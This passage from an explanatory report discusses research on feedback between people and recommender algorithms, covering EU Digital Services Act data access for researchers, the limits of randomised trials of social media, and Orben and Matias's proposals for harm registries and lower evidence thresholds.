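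Matias thinks researchers need the protection of bodies such as the Coalition for Independent Technology Research because they can't rely on companies' goodwill. He says companies welcome academics when business is good and they want the prestige, but turn on them when money is short, the public is suspicious and regulation looks likely. In 2023, when Twitter was threatening legal action against people who studied it, he said the threats had confirmed the need for the coalition. The coalition is separate from his Cornell laboratory, which runs the studies.

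### The right to data in Europe

European law now gives researchers a claim to data even when a company does not want to share it. The Digital Services Act, the European Union's main law on online platforms, puts extra duties on services that at least 10% of the EU's population use each month. Peers (2026), in *Digital Services Act*, lists access to data for researchers among these duties. A company that breaks the law can be fined up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover.

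The law also suits the study of feedback because it requires companies to assess risks that come from the design of a service, including its algorithms, "or from the use made of their services". A company therefore can't assess only its software and ignore what people do with it.

Article 40 of the Act gives researchers two ways to get data. For data that is already public, they apply directly to the platform. For other data, a national regulator must approve them as vetted researchers, and their work must concern what the law calls systemic risks in the EU. These include the spread of illegal content and harm to elections, public health or children. Ireland's media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, tells applicants in *Vetted Researcher Data Access* to consider first whether public data would be enough.

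The second route has been open since 29 October 2025 and, according to Agence Europe's *DSA* (2025), covers data about how platforms' recommendation systems and algorithms operate. The European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026) reports that regulators had received 49 applications by 19 May 2026 and were still assessing them. Brandstätter's *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review* (2026) reports that a Commission official said at the time that no researcher had yet obtained any data this way.

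The Commission has done more to enforce the first route. It has opened several cases over researchers' access to public data, accepted commitments from the shopping site AliExpress and fined X. At a conference in September 2026, Katrin Weller of the German research institute GESIS called Article 40 helpful but imperfect, according to notes in Bruns (2026), *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act*.

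Reddit came under the stricter rules on 31 August 2026, after its EU audience passed 45 million people a month (Schumacher, *EU puts ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under stricter rules*, 2026). The Law Society of Ireland's *ChatGPT faces extra obligations under DSA* (2026) says Reddit has four months to comply, which means until about the end of the year.

A researcher who wanted to repeat the r/worldnews experiment could then ask for some of the internal data that Matias lacked. The application would have to show that the data was relevant to one of the systemic risks the law covers, such as harm to public debate. Article 40 would not let the researcher change Reddit's ranking, so the experiment would still need willing moderators or people who agreed to install an extension.

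The rules may change again. On 4 December 2026, the European Commission began collecting evidence to evaluate the whole Act. It aims to finish the evaluation by November 2027. *Commission seeks feedback on Digital Services Act* invites academics to respond by 22 January, but does not name researchers' access to data among the provisions for review.

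## How have other researchers responded, and how has Matias developed the argument?

The essay has drawn few direct replies. In June 2023, a month after it appeared, *Nature* printed a letter called "Adaptive algorithms: users must be more vigilant", whose title and timing suggest it may have been a reply to Matias. Mark Buchanan's column "Supervise the algorithms", which *Nature Physics* published the same year, has a title that fits the essay's argument, but he may not have been responding to it. Most of the relevant work comes from Matias himself and from researchers who seem to have reached similar views independently.

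The letter's title raises a fair question: if adaptive algorithms learn from what people do, could people protect themselves by being more careful?

### Can users protect themselves?

*Why do people resist algorithms?* (2022), a study of short-video app users, gives some support to this idea. It concludes that users gain more control over what they see as they understand the software better. For example, someone who knows that an app counts viewing time can skip videos quickly to avoid getting similar ones.

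Many people would find this hard. According to *Resistance or compliance?* (2025), the software is so opaque that most people don't notice it while they browse. König (2022), in *Challenges in enabling user control over algorithm‑based services*, adds that users who want to configure an algorithm must understand the software and also work out what they want from it. *Human bias in algorithm design* (2023) points out that people often lack the time or motivation to choose carefully, so they fall back on habit, which an algorithm can treat as a considered preference. Somebody who watches gossip videos when tired may get more of them, even if they would rather watch something else.

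Better education might help with all of this, but it can't protect people from what other users do. In *Human-AI Coevolution*, Pedreschi, Pappalardo and colleagues (2023) give the example of Leonia, a small New Jersey town. In 2017, navigation apps sent drivers off congested highways and into its narrow streets, and residents couldn't get out of their driveways. Not having the apps didn't protect them. Nohemi Gonzalez couldn't have made herself safer by being careful on YouTube either, since her family's complaint was about what the site recommended to others.

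Individual caution also does little to change a ranking. In the earlier example of two posts with 11 and 10 votes, suppose one visitor in ten becomes wary and stops voting. The top post gains 7.2 votes a round instead of 8, and the lower post gains 1.8 instead of 2. After ten rounds the scores are 83 and 28, and everybody still sees the same post on top.

Two extra early votes for the lower post would have reversed the order, so a few people who act together can achieve more than a larger number who quietly withdraw. But they need to know how the algorithm will respond, and even the experienced moderators of r/worldnews made a prediction that their experiment didn't support. Users' vigilance helps only if somebody has done the kind of research Matias wants.

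### Similar research programmes

Several groups have called for a field that studies people and software together, but they don't all have the same software in mind.

Lewandowsky, Robertson and DiResta (2023) take a position close to Matias's in *Challenges in Understanding Human-Algorithm Entanglement During Online Information Consumption*. They study the algorithms that select what people see on social media and search engines. They place "entanglement" on a scale from implicit to explicit demand, roughly from feeds based on predictions of users' interests to search engines that respond to users' queries. They argue that these interactions can have lasting effects because they change the structure of people's social networks.

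Pedreschi and colleagues also focus on recommenders. Their "human–AI coevolution" is much the same idea as human–algorithm feedback, but they apply it to online shops, navigation and generative AI as well as social media.

In *Human-machine social systems*, Tsvetkova, Yasseri and colleagues (2024) study groups where many people and many autonomous machines act on one another, such as financial markets and Wikipedia. They deliberately leave out recommenders, which they class as background infrastructure, so their programme covers the essay's example of the 2010 stock market crash but not its YouTube case. They conclude that trading algorithms made the crash worse but didn't cause it, which agrees with the University of Auckland's summary of the essay.

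In *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines*, Yasseri, Cui and Mutzner (2026) have since narrowed the gap. Their October review builds on the work of Tsvetkova and colleagues but counts recommenders among the artificial agents that sociologists should study.

The recommendations differ too. Lewandowsky, Robertson and DiResta ask for transparency, more data sharing and better protection for outside researchers, which Matias's coalition also defends. Pedreschi and colleagues want to measure what changes each time a company retrains its recommender. Researchers would need to know what the recommender suggested, how people reacted and how the company used those reactions to retrain it. Existing data usually show what people chose, but not what the recommender had suggested to them.

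Until such data exist, researchers can learn something from simulations. Pedreschi and colleagues describe one in which software sends police each day to the districts with the most predicted crime. The officers report the crimes they find there, and the software uses those reports in its next prediction. Over time, the simulated distribution of crime diverges from the historical record. The researchers who built the simulation proposed a correction that makes the software less likely to send officers back to a district as their own discoveries enter the data. Matias and Wright hoped simulations would provide this sort of general knowledge, although a simulated city can't show how large the problem is in a real one.

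Pedreschi and colleagues also want governments to spread ownership of what they call the "means of recommendation" across many smaller companies, a political aim that goes well beyond Matias's research programme.

Tsvetkova and colleagues advise policymakers to protect the diversity of machines. If many trading programs use the same information and have the same goal, they may all sell at once. Wikipedia's tools are more varied. When its anti-vandalism program ClueBot NG stopped working, human editors and other software still removed the vandalism, but more slowly. Someone who studied a single recommender would be unlikely to think of diversity as a remedy.

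There is no sign that the essay inspired the two larger programmes. Neither Pedreschi and colleagues nor Tsvetkova and colleagues cite it in the preprints of their papers, and Yasseri and colleagues don't cite it either. All three groups cite "Machine behaviour", a 2019 *Nature* article in which Iyad Rahwan and colleagues proposed studying the behaviour of intelligent machines. A shared background could explain much of the resemblance. The agreement makes it more likely that Matias identified a real gap, but it doesn't show that the new science can fill that gap.

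### What randomised trials can miss

Matias relies heavily on field experiments to fill the gap. Bak-Coleman, Lewandowsky and colleagues (2025), in *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research*, warn that the most common type of experiment is poorly suited to questions about society. Their co-author Amy Orben, a Cambridge psychologist, also wrote with Matias that year.

A typical trial, like the browser experiments, changes only some people's feeds, so it can't show what would happen if everyone's feed changed. People on social media affect one another, so the effect on a whole society may be very different from the sum of the individual effects.

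One experiment on Facebook shows how large the difference can be. Some American users could share that they had voted and see how many others had done so. The direct effect was 60,000 extra votes, and these users' influence on their friends added 280,000 more. Counting only the direct effect would have missed more than four-fifths of the total.

Participants can also affect the comparison. A person who switches to a chronological feed, which shows the newest posts first, still sees posts that friends found through the algorithm and shared. The algorithm therefore still influences the group that is supposed to be free of it, which shrinks the measured difference between the groups.

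The timing of a study can also make its results misleading. Bak-Coleman and colleagues compare short social media trials to a two-week study of people giving up smoking, who would probably become irritable and gain weight, making smoking look beneficial. Taking something away also doesn't necessarily undo its effects. In a 2026 experiment on X, switching from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one affected people's political views, but switching the other way showed no effect. Yasseri and colleagues describe a similar result from a study of pairs of people who drove robotic vehicles remotely. Steering assistance made the drivers less likely to return each other's concessions, and this continued after the researchers turned the assistance off.

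In *Notes on Randomized Controlled Trials for Studying Social Media Harms*, Felton (2026) applies the same reasoning to teenagers. Most trials measure what happens when one teenager quits while their friends stay online. But critics of social media worry about a whole generation adopting it, which could change social life enough to harm even those who abstain.

For these reasons, Bak-Coleman and colleagues expect trials to underestimate the effects of social media more often than exaggerate them. A finding of little or no effect, such as the result from Liu and colleagues' imitation of YouTube, is therefore less reassuring. It still isn't evidence of harm, and Bak-Coleman and colleagues acknowledge that feedback can also weaken or reverse an individual effect.

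Trials can also make a remedy look more effective than it is. Community Notes, which adds crowd-sourced fact-checks to misleading posts, did well in experiments. But a model based on data from the 2020 US elections predicted that it would barely change how much misinformation people saw, because posts from influential accounts can spread widely before a note appears. Later observations confirmed that the notes were too slow to reduce engagement much.

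Matias's Reddit experiment avoids some of these problems because it measured the algorithm's response, a part of the feedback that most trials of individuals leave out. But the articles in the experiment could still affect one another's ranks.

One solution is to randomise whole communities or networks of friends, as technology companies already do when they test products. This makes the results much less precise. Suppose a trial has 10,000 people in 50 communities of 200, and members of the same community are slightly alike, with a correlation of 0.05 in whatever is being measured. To adjust for this, researchers divide the sample size by 1 + (200 − 1) × 0.05, or about 11, so the trial is only about as precise as one with 900 unconnected people.

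Bak-Coleman and colleagues also recommend combining trials with long-term observation and mathematical models, as climate scientists and epidemiologists do. These methods depend on different assumptions, so a result that all of them produce is less likely to come from one faulty assumption. Experiments would remain important to the science that Matias proposes, but researchers could rarely settle a question about society with them alone.

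### Orben and Matias on slow evidence

Larger trials and years of observation delay results, and the software keeps changing. "Scientific research can be out of date by the time it is completed," Matias told the University of Cambridge. In a 2025 article in *Science*, he and Orben argue that this delay helps technology companies avoid regulation.

The University of Cambridge's account of the article describes a cycle in which companies spend too little on safety research, leaving the work to independent scientists who lack money and data. Those scientists can't produce strong evidence of cause and effect in time, so governments find it harder to regulate. The companies then have even less reason to pay for safety research.

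Orben and Matias's first proposal is to collect evidence sooner, through public registries where people can report harm. They compare these to the systems for reporting polluted waterways and car crashes. Existing records of deaths or domestic violence could also include whether digital technology was involved.

*Bad If True*, from the American consumer organisation Consumer Reports, illustrates the need with the case of Ian Russell, who wanted to understand what part technology platforms had played in the death of his 14-year-old daughter, Molly. He had her phone, but technology companies took years to give a British coroner's court data about her final months. Personalised software makes such cases harder to investigate because researchers who try the same service may see something completely different.

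A registry could show that many families have the same worry, but it couldn't show how common the harm is or what caused it. The number of reports would depend on publicity and on who knows about the registry. A car crash is also much easier to identify than a feed that has made somebody's depression worse. Such reports are therefore more useful for choosing what to study than for assigning blame.

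The second proposal is "minimum viable evidence". Researchers often have to show that a technology causes harm before they can test a remedy. Orben and Matias would let policymakers and researchers lower the threshold of evidence, so that they can test remedies while research into the harm continues. Panels drawn from affected communities or the wider public, or "science courts" of experts who make rapid assessments, could set the threshold.

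The threshold would fall further if a company obstructed or failed to support independent research and wasn't open about its own safety tests. This rule would stop a company from benefiting from uncertainty it helped to create, though obstruction doesn't make a suspected harm more likely to be real.

The 2023 essay was mainly about a gap in knowledge, which Matias expected to take ten to twenty years to fill. The 2025 article is about what to do in the meantime. It adds a way to start testing remedies before the explanation is complete, and raises the question of who should decide when the evidence is good enough.

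### The risk of false alarms

The most serious objection is that a lower threshold would lead people to act on harms that don't exist. Suppose, as an invented example, that people report 100 possible harms, of which 20 are real. A high threshold that accepts half of the real harms and 5% of the others gives 10 real harms and 4 false alarms. A lower threshold that accepts 90% of the real harms and 30% of the others gives 18 real harms and 24 false alarms. The lower threshold finds eight more real harms, but most of the cases it accepts are mistakes.

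Whether that is worthwhile depends on the action taken in each case. The 24 mistakes would waste some time and money if they led to small, reversible tests, but could do a lot of damage if they led to bans. The University of Cambridge describes the lower threshold as one for testing remedies, which makes the proposal much easier to defend. Orben adds that such tests can also help to pinpoint harms.

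But even a well-meant remedy can go wrong, as Instagram's search restrictions did, so tests would need to start small and have clear rules for stopping. False alarms would also take up the time of independent researchers, who Orben and Matias themselves say already have too few resources.

Consumer Reports offers a partial answer in describing another of the pair's ideas, a "Bad if true" list of possible digital harms. Entries would move up, down or off the list as evidence came in, and scientists would keep high standards for questions that need a conclusive answer. Pooling evidence would also make people less likely to rush to a conclusion after a single study. Bak-Coleman and colleagues, including Orben, add that waiting has risks if a harm turns out to be real.

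These safeguards would work only if somebody removed false alarms promptly. Consumer Reports expects investors and regulators to watch the list, so a company could lose money over an entry that later proved wrong. The company would have a good reason to help researchers check the entry quickly, provided that the evidence could get it removed.
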